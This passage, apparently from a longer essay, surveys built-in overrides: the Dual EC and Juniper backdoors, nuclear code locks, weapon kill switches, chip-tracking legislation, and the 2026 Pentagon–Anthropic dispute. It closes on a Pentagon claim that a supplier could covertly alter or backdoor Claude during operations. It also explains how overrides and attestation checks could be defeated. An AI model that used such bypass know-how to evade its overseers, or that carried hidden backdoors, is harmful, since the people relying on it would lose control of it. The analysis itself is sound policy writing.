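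The same thing happens with the remainders that Alice and Bob used to agree on a key, where raising to a power takes the place of multiplying. Let Q be 5 and P be 17, and take all remainders after dividing by 23. The secret number d is 7, because 5^7 leaves a remainder of 17. If the state is 3, the output is the remainder of 5^3, which is 10, and the next state is the remainder of 17^3, which is 14. An eavesdropper who sees only the 10 but knows the secret 7 can find the next state by working out the remainder of 10^7, which is also 14. She can then predict the next output, the remainder of 5^14, which is 13.

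The real generator leaves 16 bits off each output, so the eavesdropper must try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do easily. Without d, she would have to calculate it from P and Q, and anyone who could do that could break elliptic-curve cryptography in general. The holder could publish the whole design and keep only d secret. This came much closer than a shortened key to giving access to "nobody but us".

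In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed what someone who knew d could do, but they could not show that anyone knew it. In September 2013, a *New York Times* article based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, strongly implied that the NSA had weakened Dual EC on purpose. NIST then withdrew its recommendation.

### Juniper's firewalls

Organisations, including parts of the US government, used Juniper's NetScreen firewalls to encrypt traffic between their sites. In October 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to the firewalls' software. Checkoway and colleagues worked out what happened next by comparing dozens of versions of the software.

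After the Snowden story, Juniper gave its customers two reasons not to worry. It used its own value of Q instead of NIST's, and it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator so that nobody outside would see it. The first reason helps only if nobody knows the d that belongs to Juniper's Q, and Juniper has never explained how it chose that Q. The second reason was wrong because a programming error kept the second generator from ever running. The firewall also sends a random number unencrypted at the start of each connection, and the 2008 release lengthened that number from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs at least about 26 bytes to recover Dual EC's state, so the old length would have protected the customers.

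An accredited laboratory had examined the product and missed the error. That is a bad sign for plans that rely on inspectors to confirm that an override still works, although inspectors looking for one particular mechanism might do better.

In 2012 somebody gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced the constant Q with a different value. The intruder presumably knew the d for the new value, and so gained access while anyone who knew the old d lost it. Nobody had to break the mathematics, which still protected the holder of d as designed. A ruler who controlled the software of an automated force might similarly change it to accept a new key instead of a court's.

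Juniper distributed the altered constant in its official releases for more than three years, so checking that an update came from Juniper would not have revealed the change. Testing the random numbers would not have revealed it either, because they look equally random with any Q unless the tester knows d. In 2013, Juniper assured customers that it used its own constant, but the firewalls it was shipping at the time contained the intruder's.

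Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that it had found "unauthorized code" during an internal review. Outside researchers identified the change within five days, according to Cryptography Engineering's *On Juniper backdoor* (2015). To confirm that the attack was practical, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed a constant whose secret value d they knew, and decrypted their own test connections. They did not identify the intruder. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government.

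Dual EC made a difference, even though an intruder who can edit a company's source code can do almost anything. It let the intruder decrypt recorded traffic without logging in to the firewall, after replacing only a few constants. Checkoway and colleagues argue that building such a capability from nothing would have required extensive changes that somebody might have noticed. Juniper's engineers had already done that work in 2008, whether or not they understood what they were building. Somebody also added a hidden password to the same software that let its owner log in as an administrator, but using it meant logging in to the firewall, and researchers found it quickly once they looked.

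Juniper's first fix restored its old value of Q but kept the Dual EC generator. The company agreed to remove the generator only after the researchers' findings reached the press.

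## Code locks on nuclear weapons

The permissive action link is the best-known built-in restraint on military force, and the United States has used it since the 1960s. It is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon, and it acts as a kind of approval requirement because the weapon cannot explode until somebody enters the right number.

The details of the locks are secret. Much of what is publicly known comes from Steven Bellovin, a cryptographer who co-wrote "Keys Under Doormats". He pieced it together from library books, laboratory reports and declassified papers. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) says he has never had a security clearance and still knows nothing definite about how the locks work.

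### American weapons on allied soil

In the 1950s the United States feared a Soviet tank invasion of Western Europe and could not keep enough troops there to stop one, so it stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. Under American law only the president could authorise their use, but control on the ground was much looser. At a German airfield, American inspectors found a nuclear-armed plane ready to take off with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to leave, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

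President Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. He stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way. On 6 June 1962 he ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use it. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) came with a paper by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest:

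- stop a single deranged person
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle
- make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it

Wiesner expected the available locks to stop a deranged individual and deter unauthorised use by troops. Full protection against seizure would need weapons that destroyed themselves when somebody tampered with them. He set out five possible programmes, and Kennedy chose the broadest, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

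Wiesner also reassured the president that any level of command could keep the numbers. In an emergency, headquarters could give them to the American custodian beside the weapon, restoring the readiness and control that existed before the locks. The locks could therefore give the president tight control or almost none, depending on who knew the numbers.

The armed forces opposed the locks because they resented the suggestion that the president could not trust them, and feared that a lock might stop a weapon from working. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) adds that senior generals disliked Kennedy, whom they considered too young, inexperienced and liberal. The generals later accepted the locks because locked weapons could be kept closer to the front, where Soviet troops might capture them but could not use them. Some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974.

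### How the lock works

A nuclear weapon explodes only if enough electricity reaches its detonators. A 1961 design placed a small coded receiver deep inside the weapon, where it interrupted the arming circuits until it received the right code. The crew could send the code through a socket near the weapon's surface, which was connected to the receiver by a cable.

The earliest locks used three-digit codes. Some later ones used four digits, so that two people could each know half the code, and recent models use six or 12. There are a million possible six-digit codes. An attacker who tried one every 38 milliseconds, the speed of Matt Blaze's attack on the Clipper chip, could go through all of them in less than 11 hours. Newer locks therefore disable the weapon after too many wrong tries. The limit is secret, but if it were ten, a thief who guessed would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding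 a six-digit code and a 1 in 100 billion chance of finding a 12-digit one.

A lockout triggered by wrong codes would be a weakness in an override, but it does little harm on a nuclear weapon. Anyone entering wrong codes usually has physical access to the weapon already, and its owner would prefer that it be disabled.

A thief could also ignore the code and rewire the weapon, which was difficult but possible with early locks. Designers put false markings on some of these locks to mislead anyone without the manual. Later they buried the lock deeper and surrounded it, or the whole weapon, with a protective skin. Piercing the skin damages the weapon so badly that it has to go back to the factory. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who said that a bypass should be about as complex as "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". According to published accounts from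 the 1980s, even a thief with the full drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off such a weapon without the code. Bellovin thinks the newest type of lock is probably impossible to bypass, although outside researchers have not been able to test this.

His lesson for computer security is to find the one path that every use must take and block it. The lock should also not contain the secret that opens it, so that an attacker who takes it apart learns nothing useful. An override that relied on digital signatures would meet the second condition, but it is harder to find a path that a robot cannot do without. A thief who breaks open a nuclear weapon may have to machine the plutonium again, which few people can do. With a robot, a technician could replace the computer that checks the court's signature and keep the motors, sensors and guns.

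The lock's designers also faced easier opponents than the designers of an override would. They were trying to stop thieves, allies and disobedient crews, none of whom had a nuclear weapons factory. The American government has one and could remove its own locks whenever it wanted, just as an army could remove an override.

### Always and never

*Nuclear Surety*, part of an official Department of Defense handbook, says that a nuclear weapon must always explode on its target when the president orders it and never in any other circumstances. The risk of an accidental nuclear explosion must be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in a plane crash or a fire.

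Separate safety devices, such as parts that fail early in a fire and disable the weapon, guard against accidental detonation. Some of them also need a coded signal, but the pattern is not secret, because it only has to be one that lightning or a short circuit would not produce by chance. A permissive action link needs a secret code because it has to stop people, who could use the code if they learned it.

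Anything that can keep a weapon from exploding by mistake might also keep it from exploding on command. With code locks, an attack that destroys every copy of the code would disable an entire force of 1,000 missiles, whereas a single jammed lock would disable only one.

In a letter published by Arms Control Wonk as *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008), the former launch officer Bruce Blair explained that military commands hold the codes that unlock American missiles, and spread copies widely so that an attack on the top headquarters could not paralyse the force. The president has codes too, but Blair wrote that these are neither necessary nor sufficient to launch anything.

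Keeping copies of the code at more headquarters makes it more likely to survive an attack, but also more likely to leak. As an invented example, suppose each headquarters independently has a 50% chance of surviving an attack and a 1% chance of leaking its copy. With ten headquarters, the chance that at least one copy survives rises to 99.9% (1 − 0.5^10), but the chance of at least one leak rises to nearly 10% (1 − 0.99^10). A court that kept spare copies of an override key would face the same tradeoff.

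Commanders objected even more strongly to any means of stopping a missile after launch. General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command (SAC), said that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let enemy agents "dud" the missiles. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, a company blog post, takes the remark from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. Power's argument was much the same as the cryptographers', and it is a serious objection to a stop command. But Power was not neutral about restraints on his command, and a general who served under him later admitted he had worried that Power "was not stable".

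### The dispute over the eight zeros

Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO commands, so it did not settle whether to put locks on Minuteman, the main long-range missile based in the United States. In *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), the Department of Defense postponed that decision until a feasibility report was ready. Robert McNamara, defence secretary until 1968, later said he had personally made sure the missiles got locks.

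Blair (2004) recounts in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that SAC had quietly set the locks to 00000000. In the early 1970s his launch checklist required crews to make sure that no digit other than zero had been dialled in. He wrote that SAC worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock getting in the way of an authorised one. When Blair told McNamara in January 2004 that everybody had known the combination, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

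The House Armed Services Committee eventually asked the military whether this was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A manual in force from June 1973 shows a panel with eight dials, all at zero, and gives this as their normal setting. To unlock the missiles, the crew turned a switch beside the dials, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. The March 1978 manual has one. According to SAC's official history for 1977, the change was made because SAC was removing the code from the underground launch centres so that crews would have to receive it with the order to fire.

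These documents show that Blair was right on the main point, that until 1977 a crew could unlock its missiles without a number from anybody outside the bunker. The denial might be true in a narrow sense. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch released a "secure code", so the panel may have contained some other number, and the zeros may have been only a setting on the dials. But the crew had the code in front of them either way, and the answer given to Congress hid this.

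A launch still required two officers to turn two keys, several metres apart, within seconds of each other. According to accounts Bellovin has read, launch officers worked out that one person could turn both keys with a spoon and a piece of string.

It is not entirely clear why SAC changed the system in 1977. Blair had lobbied the Air Force and Congress after leaving the service in 1974, and Bellovin gives him the credit. The SAC history suggests that SAC wanted to save money on crews by letting one of the two officers sleep during a shift, and needed a technical safeguard to make up for having only one officer awake. Both explanations may be partly right, but SAC, like the generals in Europe, accepted an effective lock when it got something in return. A legislature that made an override a condition of funding would offer a similar bargain.

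SAC made the lock useless without breaking or removing it, so an inspector who checked only that every launch centre had one would have found nothing wrong.

### Submarines without locks

Britain's nuclear missiles have no permissive action links. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), by a retired rear admiral who worked on British nuclear command from 2008 to 2014, explains why. Only the prime minister can order a launch, but an attack could kill the prime minister and every deputy. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter to the submarine commanders, who may open it only after a long series of checks suggests that Britain has suffered a devastating strike. If the missiles needed a code from London, an enemy could prevent the submarines from launching by destroying the city, so each submarine carries everything it needs to launch.

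Britain relies on officers checking one another instead of a lock. Two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate a launch order with separate sets of cryptographic material. In 2007 the BBC reported that a captain could in theory fire without a code from the prime minister's office. The defence ministry replied that such locks were "not relevant", because a launch takes a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007). For the WE177, a British bomb that entered service in 1966, posters in an aviation forum thread titled *WE177* recall a single enabling key and a rule that nobody could be alone with the weapon.

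The Soviet Union took a similar view. It declined an American offer of lock technology in 1971, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people", a phrase Bellovin quotes.

Britain can do without code locks because its submarine crews might refuse to take part in a mutiny. The designers of an automated submarine would still have to worry about an attack on London, but they could not rely on a crew of 150 to stop a rogue captain.

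### Inert by default, and loyal to the centre

A permissive action link enables a weapon and does not have to reach out and stop one. If the holder loses the code, the weapon stays inert, as machines under a renewal requirement eventually would. (Some models also accept a code that disables the weapon, but this is an extra function.)

A code lock on a nuclear weapon blocks every use until someone enters the code, so it does not have to interpret orders. A country can leave the weapons locked for decades because it hopes never to use them. Police robots would work every day, so a court could not keep them locked until it approved each action. It could require approval only for certain orders, such as entering parliament, but each robot would then have to recognise those orders. A ruler could get around this by describing the storming of parliament as a rescue, or by sending the robots to the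 building one street at a time.

The other difference from an override is political. *Always/Never*, an official account from Sandia National Laboratories, which developed the locks, presents them as a way to improve presidential control. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* likewise considers it a virtue that American launch procedures take authority away from the military and concentrate it in the presidency. The locks also suit a country that stations weapons abroad. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has used them as a model for controlling other weapons.

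A code lock can protect an elected government from its own generals. During a generals' revolt against Charles de Gaulle, the French government ordered the detonation of a nuclear device in Algeria to keep it out of the rebels' hands. A good lock would have made the detonation less urgent. But it would not stop a president from misusing the weapons himself, because the codes would come with his order.

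The president's own services also maintain the system. The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes for enabling and launching Minuteman missiles, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. They have good reason to make the locks work, since the locks keep weapons under their superiors' control. An override meant to restrain a ruler would need similar agencies to repair the receivers, load the court's keys and install software updates, even though the ruler would be their boss. Strategic Air Command left its missile locks open for years although the defence secretary wanted them closed, and he had authority over its generals, which a court would not have.

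## Switches held by suppliers of weapons and chips

When the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, it took enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions. Its fighters paraded the weapons, then used them to seize the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces. American aircraft were soon bombing vehicles that the United States had supplied. In *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, published in Scientific American, Jonathan Zittrain argued that somebody should have been able to disable the equipment remotely, as the owner of a stolen iPhone can disable the phone.

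A country that locks its own nuclear weapons keeps the codes within its own chain of command. Zittrain's proposal raised the possibility that the seller of a weapon, or an international body, could hold the switch instead. Neither would answer to the buyer's government, so either could in principle restrain it.

### Weapons that expire

Zittrain's simplest design would give any weapon with onboard electronics an expiry date, which satellites would extend by sending the weapon a digitally signed signal. Renewals would arrive routinely unless someone had stolen the weapon.

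He told Popular Science, in *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, that this design limits the damage a hacker can do, because someone who forged the renewal signal could keep a weapon working past its expiry date but could not disable it early. An enemy could still disable weapons by jamming the signal until they expired. If a daily signal extended a weapon's life to 30 days from that moment, a jammer would have to block every signal for a month, but a thief could also use a stolen tank for a month. Shortening the period to six hours would stop the thief sooner, but a jammer would then need only six hours too. The same tradeoff would apply to an automated force. South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours, so a 30-day permit would not have expired in time to help its parliament.

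Zittrain considered three holders:

- The recipient. Iraq's government could have disabled the tanks that ISIS captured.
- The supplier. Weapons would become "a service rather than a product", and many buyers would go elsewhere.
- The United Nations Security Council, which would have to vote to use the switch.

A switch held by the recipient can stop thieves from using the weapons, but it can't stop the recipient from turning them on its own citizens. The supplier or the Security Council could act in that case. However, any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and Zittrain expected that one usually would. The Council would therefore be unlikely to act against a government allied with a permanent member.

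Zittrain also acknowledged that a switch might fail when needed or, worse, that an enemy might hack it and disable weapons in battle. Tanks start without a key because crews can easily lose one in combat. He worried that governments would sell more weapons if they believed they could turn them off later, which would leave everyone worse off if the switches proved easy to defeat. He accepted that physical possession of a device often means "game over" for its security, but thought a lock that took time and effort to break could still be worth having.

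In *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), the security expert Bruce Schneier linked to the proposal without taking a side, and most of his readers disliked the idea. One pointed out that missiles can sit in bunkers for 20 years with their power off, so the clock would need its own power supply. The same reader objected to a related idea, using GPS to limit weapons to one region, because cheap jammers could defeat it. Others thought that anyone with time and tools would bypass the switch.

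A commenter called MrC objected that an enemy would eventually learn to forge the stop signal, by hacking or by bribing a contractor. He thought the trick would work once, and then the surviving troops would disable the switches in their own weapons. An executive branch that wanted to remove an override could likewise use one false stop in battle as an excuse. It might even be right to remove it, and a legislature would find it hard to defend a mechanism that had just caused a defeat.

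Another reader thought a switch could work only in a weapon, such as the F-35 fighter, that depends on so much software that bypassing the switch would leave the weapon useless. But he doubted that any country would buy a weapon the United States could disarm at will.

### The Exocet codes

Zittrain assumed that a supplier with a secret switch would rarely use it, because other customers would then stop trusting the supplier. People often cite the Falklands War of 1982 as an example. On 4 May, one of Argentina's French-made Exocet missiles fatally damaged the British destroyer HMS Sheffield. Ali Magoudi, President François Mitterrand's former psychoanalyst, claimed in a 2005 book that a few days after the strike, Mitterrand told him Margaret Thatcher had threatened a nuclear attack on Argentina unless France gave her codes to disable the missiles. According to Magoudi, Mitterrand had given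 in.

This is an allegation from one man, published 23 years after the war and nine years after Mitterrand's death. No public document confirms that the codes existed. The dates are also evidence against a working stop command. Exocets hit the supply ship Atlantic Conveyor on 25 May and the destroyer HMS Glamorgan on 12 June, weeks after Mitterrand had supposedly handed over the codes. Perhaps "codes" loosely meant technical details of the missile's radar, which would have helped the British jam or decoy it.

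France's other help is better documented. France stopped arms deliveries to Argentina, which had received only five of the 14 air-launched Exocets it had ordered. John Nott, Britain's defence secretary at the time, wrote in his memoirs that France also provided the types of aircraft Argentina flew so that British pilots could train against them. France could therefore limit Argentina's use of French weapons without a switch inside them.

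### The F-35 and its spare parts

In March 2025, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it. Politicians in several European countries that had bought or ordered the American F-35 then worried that Washington could ground the planes. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence electronics company, told the newspaper *Bild* that the "kill switch" was more than a rumour, but that it would be easier to ground the plane through its mission-planning system.

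The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said the plane had no kill switch. Switzerland's defence ministry and Belgium's military chief also denied that the United States could turn the planes off remotely. Nobody has published evidence of such a switch, but outsiders cannot rule one out because they cannot inspect all of the plane's software.

No one disputes that foreign buyers of the F-35 depend on the United States. The plane needs software updates, spare parts from an international supply system, and data files that help it recognise enemy radars and missiles. Most foreign users rely on American facilities for much of this. If Washington cut them off, their planes could still take off, but over weeks or months fewer would be fit to fly, and those still flying would be less able to survive modern defences.

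Weapons can remain usable long after their supplier withdraws support. The United States stopped supporting Iran's F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, but Iran kept some of them flying for more than four decades by smuggling parts, making its own and stripping other aircraft. A modern plane would probably be harder to maintain this way because it depends more on software.

Dependence on a supplier works like a renewal requirement without a fixed expiry date. Zittrain noted that arms sellers already rely on batteries that expire and maintenance that thieves cannot do. This dependence has a security advantage over a stop command, because nobody can ground the whole fleet in a minute with a stolen key. But it would also act too slowly to stop a coup that takes one night, and a government that planned ahead could stockpile parts.

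### Starlink in Ukraine

A supplier has much faster control over a weapon that depends on the supplier's continuous service. Ukraine's army has relied since 2022 on Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to direct drones and artillery. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered an engineer to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. According to the report, which cited people familiar with the order, at least a hundred terminals lost service, including in the Kherson region. Troops lost contact with one another, drones lost their connection, and an attempt to encircle Russian forces stalled.

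SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts it disputed. Musk's order therefore remains a detailed allegation. Ukrainian soldiers and officials had described Starlink outages at the front in the autumn of 2022, but an outage alone does not show who caused it or why.

In September 2023 Musk said he had refused an emergency request to turn on Starlink near Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, because he thought Ukraine wanted to use it to attack the Russian fleet. Walter Isaacson had first written that Musk switched off existing coverage, but he corrected this. Refusing to extend a service is different from cutting it in the middle of an operation, but either way one businessman decided whether a country could carry out an attack.

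In November 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military network, were hampering defences against drones, but SpaceX denied slowing the network down, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Whoever runs a network can stop machines that depend on it without installing anything in them. That would solve one problem for an override, because an army's technicians could not remove the switch by opening up a robot. They could still connect the robots to a different network, or change the software so that the robots kept going without a connection. The army would also have a good military reason to do so, since an enemy will try to jam any link. And a private owner who can stop an army without a vote or a court ruling is independent of the executive, but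 is not accountable to the legislature either. (The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in 2026 raised a related question about a supplier's control.)

### Nvidia's case against a switch

People debating controls on AI chips have explicitly cited the encryption debate. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that train and run AI systems, and American export rules restrict which of them it can sell to China. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown as mature technologies.

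The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had a back door. It had another reason to discourage purchases, because China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But American proposals for future chips had given it a plausible argument against a chip already on sale. A supplier can lose business because buyers suspect a switch, even if no switch exists.

Nvidia answered a few days later with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which stated that its chips had none of these and never should. The company listed hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use its processors, and called a built-in switch a gift to hackers. It compared such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

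In its statement, Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as a lesson, writing that researchers had found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system, that Clipper created central weaknesses, and that the existence of government access reduced users' confidence. The claim about confidence is well supported, since few people bought Clipper phones. The claim about flaws is misleading, because Matt Blaze had shown how users could escape the government's access, not how a stranger could break into their calls. His result gives more reason to expect smugglers to disable a chip's switch than to expect hackers to trigger it.

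A remote switch would still create a target, and Nvidia could have made that argument without Clipper. Anyone who stole the signing key for a shutdown command might be able to halt data centres in many countries at once. Hospitals and radar systems are less relevant to the argument if the switch applies only to data-centre chips, although hospitals increasingly use data centres.

Nvidia had a commercial interest in opposing such switches. China accounted for about $17 billion of its sales in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or about 13% of the total. Customers who feared that Washington could turn off their chips might buy from a Chinese company such as Huawei instead. Nvidia would therefore have had good reason to publish the same statement even if a safe switch were possible, though that does not make its security argument wrong.

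### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act, the proposal that had caught Beijing's attention, was meant to detect chip smuggling to China. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the House version, from May 2025, would require companies to equip chips with location-verification technology before exporting them. That month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of such smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

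Later drafts were less demanding. In July 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) changed the requirement that chips be "outfitted with" security mechanisms to say they must be "secured by" them, and extended the deadline from 180 days to a year. The new wording can include checks made outside the chip. The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed as an addition to the annual defence bill lets the Commerce Department choose from several methods:

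- regular inspections or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- statements from a reliable company, usually American, that it still controls all of them
- signals exchanged between a chip and a trusted server to establish roughly where the chip is
- other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The signal method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server sends the chip a new number, and the chip signs it with a private key and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the exchange takes. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within five milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. A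 smuggler can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it appear closer.

The method fails if someone extracts the chip's private key. A smuggler could then leave a small computer in Singapore to answer the server while the chip ran in China.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document supporting the bill, argues that the comparison with Clipper is wrong. Location software would not read anybody's data or stop a chip from running, and Nvidia could add it in an update. The group says the software could place a chip to within about 50 miles, that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that the chip's owner would control it. That is reassuring for honest owners, but a smuggler who owned a chip could turn the software off, so the system would have to treat a missing location report as a warning. Huizenga's text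 allows for this by letting Commerce require companies to report chips whose location they cannot confirm.

An override could use a similar check. A court could regularly ask every police robot for a signed description of its software, and tell the legislature if any robot failed to respond or no longer had the override. Many AI chips can already produce such descriptions, a function called remote attestation. These checks would make it harder to remove the override secretly, though an executive branch with good laboratories might extract a robot's signing key and forge its responses.

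Inspections have simpler weaknesses. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, so a smuggler who knows the date could move chips before the inspectors come, or presumably borrow some to fill the gaps. Rehman claims no legal expertise, and the Commerce Department could still choose random visits. But the same problem applies to inspections of an army's depots for overrides.

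### What it says about kill switches

Under the June 2026 text of the act, nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The same applies to mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. This wording is weaker than the campaign group's claim that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and back doors.

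Under this wording, the act does not order the Commerce Secretary to demand a switch, but it does not clearly prohibit one either. Within two years the department would have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and it could later require those it found appropriate. Companies could argue that Congress never meant this power to cover a switch, and they might win, but an explicit ban would have settled the matter. The study would at least have to estimate the risk of new vulnerabilities and the cost of defeating each mechanism at scale, which is more than most proposals for exceptional access have included.

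The act also does not apply to chips inside the United States, and it leaves the choice of mechanism to the executive. It serves to control foreign buyers rather than to restrain the American government. Researchers have proposed chips that would run only with signatures from several parties, but the act does not require them.

### Foster's account and the defence bill

In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsored the act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could meet the tracking requirements. "They never put anything in writing," he said, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. In March Nvidia's industry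 association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster supports the bill and is describing unrecorded conversations, so his account is plausible but not proof. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. None of this contradicts Nvidia's statement about kill switches, because a company can have the ability to track chips and still think it dangerous to build a way to turn them off.

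Nvidia has since voluntarily moved closer to tracking its chips. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing power to use the Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Three days later, Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

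The act now looks likely to become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a think tank that wants it in the defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing objected in July to plans to add it and two other export measures to the bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the negotiators needed, approved adding all three on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final bill, so its wording on kill switches could still differ from the June text.

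In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill that would also stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under the export rules. The Chip Security Act left that out, but he now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which a system would verify before a chip could connect. Nvidia's concern that tracking might lead to a switch is therefore reasonable. If Washington could withdraw such licences, it could also disable a foreign army whose robots took their instructions from data centres full of American chips, whether or not that country's courts or parliament agreed.

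## The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes. The Pentagon, worried about its supplier's control over the technology, declared Anthropic a security risk. Claude contained nothing like a court's stop command, but the dispute is the clearest test so far of how an executive branch responds when it suspects that an outsider could restrain its military AI.

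### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic's terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the two lawsuits that followed, set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At first the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

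That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

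Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products somebody might sabotage, if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the second treats as essential a product that the first treats as too dangerous to use.

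Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that no military contractor could do any business with it. Two formal designations followed under different statutes, both dated 3 March. Lin wrote in an earlier ruling, reposted as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, that no domestic company had received such a designation before. On 9 March Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

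### What Anthropic could do to a model in use

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave its reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He called the model a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or back doors.

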